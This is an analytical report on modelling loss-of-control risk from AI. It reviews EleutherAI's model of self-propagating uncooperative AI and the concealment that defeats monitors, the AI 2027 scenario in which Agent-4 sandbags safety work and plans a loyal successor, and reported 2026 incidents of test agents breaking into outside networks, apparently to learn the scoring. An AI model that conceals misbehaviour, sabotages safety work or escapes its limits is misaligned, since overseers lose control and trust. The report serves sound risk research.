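Uncooperative labour has two sources. One is leakage, in which people or cooperative AI systems produce uncooperative AI through oversights or a poor understanding of what they are training. EleutherAI treats leakage as one-way because it thinks mistakes are unlikely to make AI more cooperative. The other source is self-propagation, in which uncooperative labour produces more uncooperative labour.

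People and cooperative AI counter this by building up coverage, meaning the monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data that deal with known kinds of misbehaviour. Some of the covered misbehaviour has been fixed, and the rest has been documented but not yet fixed. A single quantity, concealment, represents everything that keeps misbehaviour from being detected. Some concealment is deliberate, and some arises because larger and more automated systems are harder to inspect.

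### The equations

The model measures progress by σ, the natural logarithm of the factor by which AI labour has grown since the start, rather than by calendar time. One unit of σ is about 1.44 doublings, and a prime (′) means the change per unit of σ. This lets EleutherAI leave out the speed of AI progress. If both pools grow with a common factor that depends on time, the factor cancels when you divide one pool by the total, and only how new production is split affects the shares. A fast takeoff and a slow one then pass through the same shares on different dates.

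Let q_u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, q_c = 1 − q_u the cooperative share, and q_h human labour as a multiple of AI labour. Gross uncooperative production G is leakage from cooperative AI, plus leakage from people, plus self-propagation:

G = k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h + k_uu q_u

Fixes intercept a fraction O_fix of this. Some of the intercepted work is lost, as when a filter throws away an output, and the rest becomes cooperative, as when developers retrain a system. If δ is the fraction lost, total production is:

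F = q_c + q_h + k_uu q_u − δ O_fix G

The uncooperative share moves towards its share of new production, at a speed set by the turnover rate γ, while human labour is diluted:

q_u′ = γ((1 − O_fix)G/F − q_u)

q_h′ = −q_h

The remaining equations describe documented misbehaviour b, fixed misbehaviour s and concealment e:

b′ = c_m(q_c + q_h/a_H)/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = c_0 + a c_m q_u/F − e

Here c_m is how productive monitoring is, a_H is how good AI is at monitoring compared with people, and ρ is the rate at which developers fix documented problems. Concealment grows passively at rate c_0 and actively with the uncooperative share. The parameter a measures how much concealment a unit of uncooperative labour adds relative to the coverage added by a unit of cooperative labour. When a is 2, it adds twice as much. The last term in each equation accounts for dilution, since old coverage and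 concealment matter less as automation expands.

Developers can observe a fraction O_obs = (b + s)/(b + s + e) of current misbehaviour, but their fixes stop only a fraction O_fix = s/(b + s + e) of it.

### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fraction O_obs at the start | 50% | Test monitors caught about 30% to 90% of agents' hidden side tasks; organisations detect about 43% of cyber intrusions themselves |
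| Uncooperative share q_u at the start | 5% | Observed misbehaviour of 2.5%, divided by 50% |
| Human labour q_h at the start | 5 | An estimate that AI speeds up developers by 20%, after a discount on larger self-reported gains |
| Leakage k_cu and k_hu | 0.062 | Worked out from the other values |
| Self-propagation k_uu | 1 | An assumption that neither pool has an advantage |
| Fix rate ρ | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour halves in about four months in Anthropic's audits, and AI labour doubles in about five |
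| Active concealment a | 2 | A judgement that uncooperative AI would put more effort into the contest |
| AI versus human monitoring a_H | 1 | An assumption of equal skill |
| Monitoring c_m | About 1 | An assumption that developers fix problems as fast as they document new ones |
| Passive concealment c_0 | About 1 | Set so that O_obs stays near 50% while uncooperative labour is negligible |
| Lost fraction δ | 0.7 | A rough weighting of filters, retraining and other methods |
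| Turnover γ | 1.75 | A major model release about every six months |

The 2.5% figure has the most direct evidence. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) put Google's Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs with incentives for sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic.

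Neither figure measures what the threat model needs. When Lindner and colleagues made the simulations more realistic and removed the nudges to misbehave, sabotage tended to fall close to zero. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* also describes an auditor that tried harder to provoke sabotage, which raised the rate to as much as 8%. Much of the misbehaviour came from overeager role-play and goal-seeking. OpenAI counts made-up citations and overconfident answers as deception, and few of these would shape a successor. One of the Gemini researchers, replying to comments on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, warned against averaging complicated behaviour into a small set of numbers. The warning was about another auditing tool, but it applies even more to a threat model that reduces all misbehaviour to one share.

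Leakage has no direct evidence at all. EleutherAI assumes that today's 5% is in balance and works out how much leakage would keep it there. The calculation is short if we ignore the small amount of work lost to filters. At the start, AI contributes 1 unit of labour and people contribute 5, so total production is about 6. To keep the share at 5%, uncooperative production must be 0.30 after fixes. Fixes stop 28%, so it must be 0.30/0.72, or 0.417, before them. Self-propagation supplies 0.05, which leaves 0.367 to come from the other 5.95 units of labour:

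0.367/5.95 = 0.062

Misjudging how much misbehaviour developers see therefore makes the leakage estimate wrong too. If they see only 30% of it, the starting share is 8.3%, and the same calculation gives a leakage of nearly 0.09.

The fix rate, ρ, still depends on the speed of AI progress, which the clock was meant to remove from the model. It is 1.27 because AI labour takes about five months to double, slightly longer than the four months it takes to halve known misbehaviour. EleutherAI considers doubling times from three to seven months plausible. If AI labour doubles in three months and halving known misbehaviour still takes four, ρ falls to 0.75, which is low enough for uncooperative labour to take over completely if the other central values are unchanged. The speed of progress would stop mattering only if people fixed misbehaviour faster whenever AI improved faster.

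### A simplified version by hand

A stripped-down version shows why the share rises at all when today's level is supposed to be in balance. It is much simpler than the published model. There are no people, no work is lost, fixes always stop 28% of uncooperative production, and each step replaces the whole AI workforce. The next share is then:

0.72 × (0.062 × (1 − q_u) + q_u)

| Step | Leakage | Self-propagation | Share after fixes |
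|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 11.1% | 11.9% |

The share settles at about 14% because people no longer do any of the work, not because AI or the fixes have become worse. While people do most of the work, self-propagation accounts for only 12% of uncooperative production, because the uncooperative pool is tiny compared with everyone else. That figure rises to 46% in the first step without people. Leakage alone would not cause a problem, since EleutherAI finds that in the full model it would hold the share near 5%.

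The simplified version keeps detection constant. In the published model, a growing uncooperative pool adds to concealment and leaves less cooperative labour to build coverage. With these effects included, the uncooperative share settles at about 19%. Counting the work that filters discard raises it to about 25%, because that work can't strengthen the cooperative pool.

To check the published result by hand, we can assume the share is 25% and see whether it stays there. Coverage then grows in proportion to 0.75, passive concealment to about 0.97 and active concealment to 2 × 0.25, or 0.5. These sum to 2.22, so developers observe 0.75/2.22, or 34%, of misbehaviour. They have fixed 56% of what they observe, so fixes stop 19% of misbehaviour. Gross uncooperative production is 0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25, or 0.2965, of which about 0.24 gets through. Total production is 0.96 because filters have discarded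 some work. The uncooperative share is therefore 0.24/0.96, which is 25% again.

### What the model predicts in the central case

The central path therefore ends at 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as the high-risk line. EleutherAI calls the 10% figure somewhat arbitrary and trusts the equations only while cooperative labour greatly outnumbers uncooperative labour. A large uncooperative pool might fight back instead of hiding, and alarmed people might move resources into safety. It is safer to conclude that the share passes 10% than that it reaches 25%, because 25% is in the range where the model is least reliable.

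EleutherAI then changed one thing at a time to see what would bring the share below the line:

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from cooperative AI | About half the central value |
| Weaker self-propagation | k_uu below 0.7 |
| More effective monitoring | About three times the central value |
| Faster fixing | About six times the central value |

Even an extremely high rate of fixing leaves the share at about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have observed. Improving only the human side, for example by reducing leakage from people, doesn't help in the long run, because people end up doing a negligible part of the work.

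It makes no difference whether monitoring becomes more effective because it is easier than expected or because companies spend more on it. Either way, both passive and active concealment have to fall relative to monitoring. Cutting active concealment to a third while leaving passive concealment unchanged brings the share only to about 20%. Most of the concealment in the central case comes from the growing complexity of AI systems, so an analyst who considered only deceptive AI would aim the remedy at the smaller source. EleutherAI concludes that the world should invest roughly three times as much in safety, subject to the model's many caveats.

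The central path is slow. AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year, and the share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after that. It doesn't pass 20% until more than five years after AI labour takes the lead, when AI labour is thousands of times as large as human labour.

EleutherAI also ran the model hundreds of times, drawing seven uncertain parameters at random. The runs that ended above 20% typically crossed 20% when AI labour was about ten times human labour, again about 1.4 years after overtaking it. The fastest quarter crossed within about five months of AI labour overtaking human labour, and the slowest quarter took more than three years. These times assume that AI labour keeps doubling every five months. Another 12% of the high-risk runs settled between 10% and 20%.

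The share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. This result depends heavily on the ranges from which the parameters were drawn, so it should not be read as a 35% chance of keeping control. The range for self-propagation was 0.85 to 1.35, so 70% of it lies above the central value of 1. It also excludes 0.7, the value that would preserve control on the central path.

The 25% plateau is fragile. With k_uu at 1.05 and everything else unchanged, the equations have no balance point below 100%, and 60% of the sampled range for k_uu is above 1.05. The plateau also depends on the lost fraction δ, which EleutherAI calls the most weakly supported parameter in the model. With the other parameters at their central values, the equations give a share of about 19% when no intercepted work is lost and about 37% when all of it is, although the post reports that its results depend only weakly on δ. The share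 is above 10% in both cases.

### What the model leaves out

The post lists its omissions openly, with a reason for many of them. These are the most important:

| Simplification | Reason or status | Effect on the uncooperative share |
|---|---|---|
| One pool for all uncooperative behaviour | More pools would need parameters that are hard to estimate | Unclear, but probably too low if a few behaviours spread very well |
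| Leakage never changes | A general presumption in favour of constant rates | Too low if alignment gets harder |
| All misbehaviour propagates itself | A stand-in for an expected future increase | Too high if most misbehaviour never does |
| Policy never changes | The forecast is for business as usual | Too high if people respond to warnings |
| Fixes never hit cooperative work by mistake | A known limitation | Mainly hides the cost of control |

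The third simplification, which matters most, is to count all present misbehaviour as self-propagating. EleutherAI acknowledges that today's AI systems are mostly bad at passing on their misbehaviour, but expects this to change. A more explicit version would start the self-propagating share near zero and let it rise, but EleutherAI put that off so that it could publish and get feedback sooner. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is self-propagating, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5%.

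So whether the result falls far above or far below the high-risk line depends on one assumption, with very little evidence on either side. That assumption also mixes a measurement of the present with a forecast. An analyst could separate the two by adding a parameter for the fraction of misbehaviour that propagates itself. Its neutral value would be 1, which restores the 25%. She could then let the fraction grow over time and argue separately about how it grows.

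The assumption that leakage stays constant is easier to defend. But there is a reason to expect leakage to rise, because more capable systems will probably pursue broader goals, which conflict more often with other things people want, such as honesty. EleutherAI replies that its starting figures come partly from tests that already put goals in conflict. The reply would be stronger if the conflicts in those tests resembled the ones a system will face when it runs a research programme.

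Using one pool leaves out a selection effect. Suppose half of all uncooperative behaviour reproduces at a rate of 0.8 and half at 1.2, so the average is 1. After one generation the faster-spreading half makes up 60% of the pool, and the average is 1.04. After two generations the average is nearly 1.08, more than enough to remove the plateau. These rates are invented, and fresh leakage would keep adding behaviour that spreads badly, so the real average might rise more slowly or not at all. An appendix to the post suggests five pools of each kind. It compares this to replacing the single infectious stage in an epidemic model with several, a standard improvement that usually fits real outbreaks better.

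The model also does not address whether cooperative AI would lead to a good future. For instance, gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did what its developers wanted.

### One extension: good and bad years

The post also gives numerical results for an extension in which self-propagation and leakage vary over time. For example, a rate could rise when a new way for uncooperative traits to spread appears, then fall once developers close it off. EleutherAI kept the same random sample and 10% line but let the two rates fluctuate. The figures below are the percentage of runs that stayed under the line. Heavy-tailed fluctuations include extreme values more often than light-tailed ones.

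| Size of fluctuations | Light-tailed | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 29% | 25% |
| 40% | 27% | 20% |

This is a nested extension, since setting the fluctuations to zero gives the original 35%. Nothing else changed, so the new factor accounts for the whole fall.

The fall occurs because a spell that favours uncooperative AI can do lasting damage, while one that favours cooperative AI adds little safety, since leakage continues and the gain disappears when the spell ends. In the worst case, people lose control during a bad spell and never reach the next good one. The model does not include such a loss of control, so EleutherAI regards this analysis as exploratory. To study volatility properly, an analyst would need to add a chance of sudden, permanent loss of control that rises with the uncooperative share. That would also supply the missing link to step 2 of the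 base model.

### Predictions

EleutherAI derives five predictions from the model. Only one has support, the prediction that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI system. The system's ability to conceal misbehaviour stays fixed, while the tools for detecting it improve. Anthropic's model cards, which describe the testing of each new AI system, often include new scores for older systems. These scores come from successive versions of Petri, an automated auditing toolkit, and the same system's score tends to rise from one card to the next.

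This fits the model but barely tests it. Anyone who thinks audits are improving would expect the same pattern, whether or not uncooperative AI propagates itself. The data already existed, so EleutherAI calls the result a "postdiction". The pattern could also have other causes, since the AI systems that judge the results change with every card, and a newer judge might be stricter or flag more innocent behaviour. The scores run from 1 to 10 and are not rates of misbehaviour, and AI models read them off bar charts. The fix rate also comes from Petri scores in Anthropic's cards, so any fault in the scoring would affect both the supporting evidence and one of the model's main inputs.

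The other predictions are more informative because they could fail:

- Audits of an old system will eventually stop finding more misbehaviour, provided that auditors test it on the kind of work it did at the time.
- Monitoring will work worst when the newest systems do work that has only just come within their reach.
- A sudden rise in uncooperative labour will produce a visible bump in observed misbehaviour.
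- Without extra safety effort, observed misbehaviour will start to curve upwards as AI takes over development.

The last of these comes closest to testing the model's structure. In the model, the curve bends upward because self-propagation becomes more important as human labour shrinks, so researchers should also find misbehaviour passing from one system to another. An upward bend without this transmission would count against the model. Current data can't settle this. EleutherAI cites OpenAI's deception rates as falling from about 4.8% for the earlier o3 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But OpenAI describes the 1.6% as significantly lower than GPT-5.1's rate and only slightly lower than GPT-5's, so the decline wasn't steady.

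Observed misbehaviour is also a useful but imperfect warning sign in the model. Among runs where the observed rate is at or below today's when AI labour equals human labour, 60% end below the high-risk line, compared with 29% of runs where the rate is higher. If the rate is measured when AI labour is five times human labour, the figures are 79% and 22%. But a low rate is only mildly reassuring and can't rule out a bad outcome, because for every good run there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely.

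EleutherAI wants developers to preserve old models, audit tools and records of how the models were used. Auditors could then apply every generation of tools to every generation of models and estimate how much the earlier audits had missed. These estimates would arrive late and wouldn't directly measure the rate of self-propagation. Measuring that rate would need separate research, because it depends on the best strategy uncooperative systems find in the real world, which is hard to simulate.

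EleutherAI's companion page, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, answers the objection that deceptive AI would break the regularities that simple models depend on. It argues that deception would distort the observed rate first, and that the rates of leakage and propagation are harder to disturb. That may be true, but deception could still make the model's estimate of leakage wrong without changing the real rate, because the estimate starts from observed misbehaviour.

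### Comparison with AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, overlaps with the model. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses an AI system, Agent-3, to help train its successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 is not actively hostile, but it is honest only about things its trainers can check. Agent-4 holds back on some safety research and plans to make its own successor loyal to itself. Agent-4 thinks in ways too alien for Agent-3 to follow, but the company's tests still raise some alarms.

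EleutherAI finds that much of the scenario matches its own model. Agent-4 meets EleutherAI's definition of uncooperative and tries to propagate itself, and oversight weakens as AI labour grows. The main difference is in leakage, which stays constant in the model. In the scenario, it jumps between two systems and later falls sharply after careful work. EleutherAI thinks leakage should vary more than it does in the model but less than it does in the scenario.

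To represent the jump, it raised leakage to 0.9 when Agent-4 arrives. Uncooperative labour takes over almost completely by the time AI labour is a hundred times human labour, but the jump causes a visible bump in observed misbehaviour because the new labour takes time to add concealment. For example, if monitors catch only 10% of misbehaviour and the uncooperative share jumps from 5% to 50%, the observed rate rises from 0.5% to 5% before concealment increases much.

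EleutherAI also built a second path that reaches the same end without a bump. On this path, leakage is about 0.47 from the start, the uncooperative share is already near 40% today, and monitors detect only about 7% of the misbehaviour. Both paths match the 2.5% that people observe now. The second requires much poorer monitoring than EleutherAI considers plausible, but EleutherAI included it to show that a gradual failure could be harder to see than a sudden one.

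In the good ending of *AI 2027*, the company returns to a design that is easier to monitor, slows down and puts far more effort into safety. EleutherAI estimated that, with leakage at 0.9, keeping control would require both fixing and monitoring to become about 30 times more productive relative to AI progress. Even then, the uncooperative share would be just over 10%. EleutherAI reads the scenario as including a tenfold slowdown and roughly a tenfold increase in safety work. If returns diminish so that ten times the work gives √10 times the results, the combined gain relative to AI progress is 10 × √10, or about 32 times.

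EleutherAI calls the agreement surprising and rightly doesn't rely on it. It chose 0.9 before seeing the result, so it didn't pick the value to produce the agreement. But the scenario's text doesn't clearly favour 0.9 over 0.8 or 0.99, and either of those would have changed the answer sharply. The size of the increase in safety work was also a guess, since the scenario gives no starting level.

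## Testing a model of something that has not happened

EleutherAI could point to one prediction that had some support, although almost anyone would have made it. Researchers usually test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as they can compare a model of flood risk with flood records. That test is harder for a model of AI catastrophe to pass, because people want to prevent the outcome that would test it.

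The September 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It deals mainly with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but also covers some loss-of-control risks. The participants thought validating and updating models were among the least developed parts of the field. Even in cybersecurity, which has some of the best evidence, the records are too poor for a proper comparison with the models. The participants found no solution to this, but they suggested several partial tests.

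Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens wouldn't settle much. Suppose one analyst puts the risk by 2050 at 3%, another puts it at 30%, and a government finds them equally credible. The first analyst therefore gives a 97% chance of no catastrophe by 2050, and the second gives a 70% chance. If none happens, the government should raise its probability that the first analyst is right from 50% to only 58%, after almost a quarter of a century of evidence.

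So the analyst has to test parts of the model, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest tests.

### Checks on paper

Some tests take an afternoon and need no evidence about AI. If the analyst sets any one step of the base model to 0, the total should fall to 0, or to the leak if she has added one. If she sets all three steps to 1, the total should be 100%. If she moves the horizon from 2050 to 2060, the total should not fall, although a single step might. Setting any added factor to its neutral value should return the old total. If she has written the argument in two ways, as Carlsmith did, the version with fewer requirements should not give the lower number.

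These checks catch mistakes in arithmetic and definitions, but they don't test whether the inputs are accurate. Inputs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 pass every check, and so do inputs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9.

### Varying the numbers

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs or structure to see how far the output or the decision changes. Suppose the analyst thinks the ranges below are plausible and changes one step at a time, leaving the other two at their usual values:

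| Step | Range | Total | Value that gives a total of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: deployment | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1% to 5% | 0.2 |
| 2: unchecked power | 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.75% to 6% | 0.13 |
| 3: irreversible loss | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.8% to 4.8% | 0.33 |

Each range includes values at which the government should not pay for monitoring. The total is 0.15% with all three steps at the low end and 16% with all three at the high end. Jackson and colleagues warn that models with little data behind them can be this unstable, which is a reason to distrust single figures. If varying one of the inputs had barely changed the total, she could have stopped worrying about that input.

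Doubling any step in a chain doubles the total, so this test ranks the steps only by how uncertain the analyst is about each one. Step 2 looks the most important in the table because she gave it the widest range in proportion to its size. She should therefore settle the ranges before she sees how they affect the total.

Some conclusions hold even when the total is this uncertain. Monitoring that halves step 2 halves the total. Preparing for recovery, which takes 0.1 off step 3, cuts the total by a third if step 3 is 0.3 and by an eighth if it is 0.8, so monitoring reduces the total more across the whole range. A government that has already decided to pay for one of the two can choose without knowing whether the risk is 0.15% or 16%. But it does need to know whether monitoring would halve step 2, which the table doesn't test.

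### Varying the structure

Changing the numbers in a model doesn't change its structure, so it can't reveal a missing pathway. Testing the structure takes longer because each new version of the model needs its own inputs. The analyst has already built four versions: one with timing, one with hard and easy alignment, one with both, and one with a leak.

Only the version with timing alone would change the government's decision, which is mildly reassuring. But the advice holding in three of four versions doesn't make it 75% likely to be right, because she chose which versions to build and could easily have built four more that included timing.

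### Which input matters most

A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids the problem that an input's effect depends on the order of the changes. It is the average effect over every possible order. Suppose an expert accepts the base model's numbers but thinks that step 1 could be as high as 0.5 and step 2 as high as 0.4. If both are that high, the total rises from 3% to 10%. The table gives each step's contribution in percentage points:

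| Change | If made first | If made second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 from 0.3 to 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Step 2 from 0.2 to 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The two Shapley values add up to the whole 7-point increase. Ten inputs have more than three million possible orders, but the analyst can cover them all by running the model 1,024 times, once for each combination of low and high values.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of inputs stays the same when different people make the estimates. Suppose a second expert puts step 1 at 0.2 but thinks it could be 0.6, and puts step 2 at 0.2 but thinks it could be 0.3. The total rises from 2% to 9%, and the Shapley values are 5 percentage points for step 1 and 2 for step 2. The ranking has reversed, so the analyst can't yet tell the government which step most needs research.

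In a plain chain, the input with the largest proportional range always ranks first, so a stable ranking of inputs shows only that the experts agree about where they are most unsure. They might agree because they have all read the same few papers. Jackson and colleagues say a stable ranking would suggest that the model's structure is at least internally coherent, but that claim is too strong for a plain chain.

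### Testing one component

Unlike these tests, partial validation brings in new evidence about the world. Researchers test a single component of the risk model because they can't test the whole. Jackson and colleagues suggest using uplift studies, which measure, for example, how much better novice hackers do at a challenge when they have unrestricted access to an AI model. The modeller compares the result with her existing estimate before updating the risk model, because the study can't test an estimate that has already been adjusted to match it.

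The base model's 0.5 probability that nobody stops a system once it has gained power can be tested this way. Suppose a company stages 20 exercises in which an AI agent quietly takes over some of its servers, and the security team fails to stop the agent in 4 of them. If the true failure rate were 0.5, the team would do this well less than 1% of the time, so 0.5 looks much too high for exercises like these. Replacing it with 0.2 would lower the total from 3% to 1.2%, and the government would no longer pay for monitoring.

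The analyst shouldn't make that change yet. The company willingly released these agents into its own network, whereas step 2 is about a system that can take power from people who are trying to keep it. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar gap in AI evaluations generally. Testers design most evaluations to give repeatable results under controlled conditions, but a risk model needs figures for opponents who adapt. The 20 exercises are good evidence for a narrow claim, but the broader claim needs a further argument. For step 3, it is hard to imagine even an exercise, because nobody can stage an irreversible loss of control.

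### Backtesting on smaller events

To backtest a model, an analyst runs it on a past period and compares the output with the record. She can't do this with catastrophes, but she can try it with precursors. Suppose she adapts the first two steps to smaller events, such as an agent keeping unauthorised access to a company's computers for a day, and the adapted model predicts six of them in 2025. One database lists five such events and another lists fifteen, so whether the model passes depends on which database she uses.

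The workshop's participants had this kind of problem in mind. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely, especially about the damage done, and that records often omit which abilities an AI system displayed. Public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. The comparison will also get harder once most attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see, because there will be no recent record of what they could have done without it.

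A good match would support the first two steps, at least for small events, but would be nearly useless for testing step 3. Fifty recoveries from fifty small incidents show that people can recover from small incidents, which is consistent with the base model.

### Recording predictions in advance

In a backtest, the analyst already knows the outcome and may have unintentionally fitted the model to it. She can avoid this by recording predictions before the results are known, as EleutherAI did for future audits.

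A prediction is most useful when two models lead to different probabilities for it. The second analyst from the start of this report gave the three steps 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, so her total was also 3%. Suppose the first analyst gives a 10% chance, and the second 25%, that by the end of 2028 an outside investigation will find a widely used AI system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. If this happens, a government that had found the two analysts equally credible should now give the second a 71% chance of having the better model. If it doesn't happen, the government should give her a 45% chance.

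Either way, the total risk in both models is still 3%. The government has learned something about which step to worry about, but very little about the size of the risk.

### What the incidents of 2026 bear on

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations during security tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI case and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

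These events are evidence about the first half of step 2, the 0.4 probability that a misaligned system gains power. They are real cases of agents getting past defences and acting outside the limits their developers had set. But the agents were being tested and weren't in wide use, so the events are weak evidence about step 1. They are better evidence for a pathway in the register of omissions, in which a system escapes a company's control before release. In the OpenAI case, step 2 wasn't completed, because it requires a system to keep its unauthorised control for 30 days. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack and moved to contain them. The incidents provide no evidence about step 3.

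Both companies also paused some of their work afterwards. This is evidence about how people respond, and it might lower the probability that nobody stops a system.

After frightening news, the analyst may want to raise every number. Raising all three probabilities by half would increase the total from 3% to about 10%, while raising only the 0.4 by half would increase it to 4.5%.

### How far to move a number

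Whether half is the right amount depends on figures that nobody outside the companies has. To estimate how often agents break out, an analyst needs to know how many chances they had and how many of the break-outs became public:

rate = reported incidents / (opportunities × fraction reported)

Suppose there are four reports. If agents had between 1,000 and 100,000 opportunities to break out, and companies reported between a tenth and all of the incidents, the rate is between 0.004% and 4%. A thousandfold range isn't much use as an input. The rate would describe break-outs in tests, so she would also need a further argument to connect it to step 2.

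She can still update the 0.4 by asking how much more likely the news would be if the true figure were higher. Suppose her 0.4 was an average, with a one-third chance that the right figure is 0.6 and a two-thirds chance that it is 0.3. Agents may have had so many opportunities that somebody would probably have reported a break-in anyway. She might then put the chance of such a report at 90% if the figure is 0.6, and 60% if it is 0.3. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each starting probability by the chance of the report:

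(1/3 × 0.9) : (2/3 × 0.6) = 3 : 4

The higher figure now has a probability of 3/7, which raises the average to 0.43 and the total to 3.2%. If there were few opportunities, the chances of a report might be 50% and 10%. The ratio would then be 5 to 2, the average 0.51, and the total 3.9%. The government should pay for monitoring in either case, so it can decide without knowing how many opportunities there were.

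Reporting bias also matters in years when no incidents are reported. Participants in the workshop worried that developers publicise their successes and not their failures. If companies hide most incidents, a year without reports is weak evidence of safety, and the analyst should lower her estimate of the risk only slightly. A rise in reports can also mislead her. If reports double in the year after a law starts requiring disclosure, most of the increase may come from the law. If two companies ran similar tests, and the first company's report led the second to check its own records, the two reports are weaker evidence than two independent reports.

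Sometimes the evidence behind an input no longer applies, and updating the input is the wrong response. Suppose the 0.5 for "nobody stops it" came from tests of security monitors against the agents of 2025, and a newer system evades those monitors. The old tests may have been accurate, but they involved different agents, so averaging their result with a new one makes no sense. The analyst should replace the number, or give it a wide range until somebody runs new tests. To notice such changes early, Jackson and colleagues recommend watching threat intelligence reports, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI services.

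She should also ask when the replacement estimate was made. An expert who gives her a number in October 2026 has presumably heard about the summer's incidents. If she then adjusts the number for those incidents, she counts them twice.

### When models agree

An analyst can also compare models with one another. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying one problem with several models that share a core assumption but simplify in different ways. If they give similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews the debate that followed and uses the term for the general practice of varying a model and seeing which results still hold.

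A standard example is the Volterra principle, which concerns a pesticide that kills both a pest and its predator. In the simplest model, the prey would multiply at rate r if there were no predators, and the predators would die off at rate m if there were no prey. Two further numbers, a and b, measure how efficiently the predators catch prey and turn them into offspring. The populations balance at these levels:

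prey = m/(ab), predators = r/a

The pesticide raises m and lowers r, so the prey become more common and the predators rarer. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and m rises from 0.5 to 0.6, there are 20% more pests and 20% fewer predators. This model is unrealistic in many ways, such as allowing a population to include half an animal. But Weisberg and Reisman found the same principle in models that simulate each animal separately.

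*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2006) describes how to draw a general claim from models that agree on a result. The modeller looks for the smallest set of features that the models share and that is enough to produce the result. She can then state a robust theorem, that the result follows wherever those features are present unless something interferes. Weisberg argues that such theorems have some degree of confirmation even when nobody has tested them directly.

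He was answering Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, who had argued in 1993 that agreement among models isn't evidence about the world. Competing models of the same thing can't be logically independent, because if one is true, the others are false. If all of them are false, they may agree only because of something they share. If we knew that one of the models was right, any result they all agreed on would be true, but we seldom know that.

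Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, accept that robustness is not empirical confirmation, but think it is useful for finding out which false assumptions a result doesn't depend on. Their example comes from economic geography, where models predict that firms will cluster if transport is cheap, economies of scale are high and market power is strong. Some modellers assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance, while others assume that part of the cargo melts on the way, like an iceberg. Firms cluster in both cases, so the prediction doesn't depend on the melting. However, this should increase our confidence only if the shared assumption, that it costs more to send goods further, is reasonably realistic.

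This is a good defence of the practice, but a large part of the objection still holds. The evidence for the shared assumption has to come from somewhere else.

The models of AI races described earlier illustrate both points. When Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the 2013 model, greater enmity still never made the players more careful, so that result doesn't depend on the best team being certain to win. But both models assume that precautions slow a team down. If safety work made AI systems easier to sell and brought in money for faster research, both models could be wrong in the same way, and comparing their results wouldn't reveal the error.

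Suppose five models each have a 20% chance of being badly wrong. All five are wrong in about 0.03% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% of cases if every error comes from one shared assumption. Building a hundred more models on that assumption wouldn't lower that 20%. Ten of the eleven models Bates found reused Carlsmith's structure, so even perfect agreement among those ten would not have tested that structure.

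To check an assumption, the analyst needs either evidence about it or a model that does without it. She may not be the best person to build that model. Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that scientists with different skills and background knowledge are more likely to try different assumptions, and that some of them will want to prove the result wrong. Failing to reproduce a result can be more informative than succeeding. Houkes and colleagues describe a model of scientists exchanging arguments that did not reproduce earlier findings about how communication affects research. The failure helped the model's builders identify assumptions that made the difference.

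### Possible and likely

Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that we can learn about the world from even the simplest models, which some philosophers doubt. He says we learn from a model when it justifies a change in our confidence in some hypothesis. He uses "minimal model" more narrowly than this report does, for a model that doesn't resemble the world, isn't bound by natural laws and doesn't isolate any real factor.

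One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups live on a checkerboard, and people move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even if everyone is content with a third of their neighbours being from their own group, the board ends up divided into separate neighbourhoods. Someone who believed segregation always requires strong prejudice now has a reason to be less sure.

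Roberto Fumagalli disagrees. In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), he objects that defenders of this view don't explain which features of a minimal model are supposed to teach us anything. He argues that we can learn about the world from such a model only if we add information or presuppositions about the world. For Schelling's board, we might add that real people have similar preferences and can afford to move. But then we are relying on a connection between the board and a city, and a minimal model in the narrow sense has no such connection. In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), he rejects a looser definition that also covers models whose resemblance to the world nobody has determined, because it would make the question trivial.

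Grüne-Yanoff and a co-author later tried to resolve the disagreement by distinguishing what is possible for all we know from what is objectively possible. They argued that minimal models can support claims about objective possibility. Fumagalli replies in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results* that such models can't do this by themselves, but he allows that we may learn what is possible from highly idealised models that omit or distort real factors.

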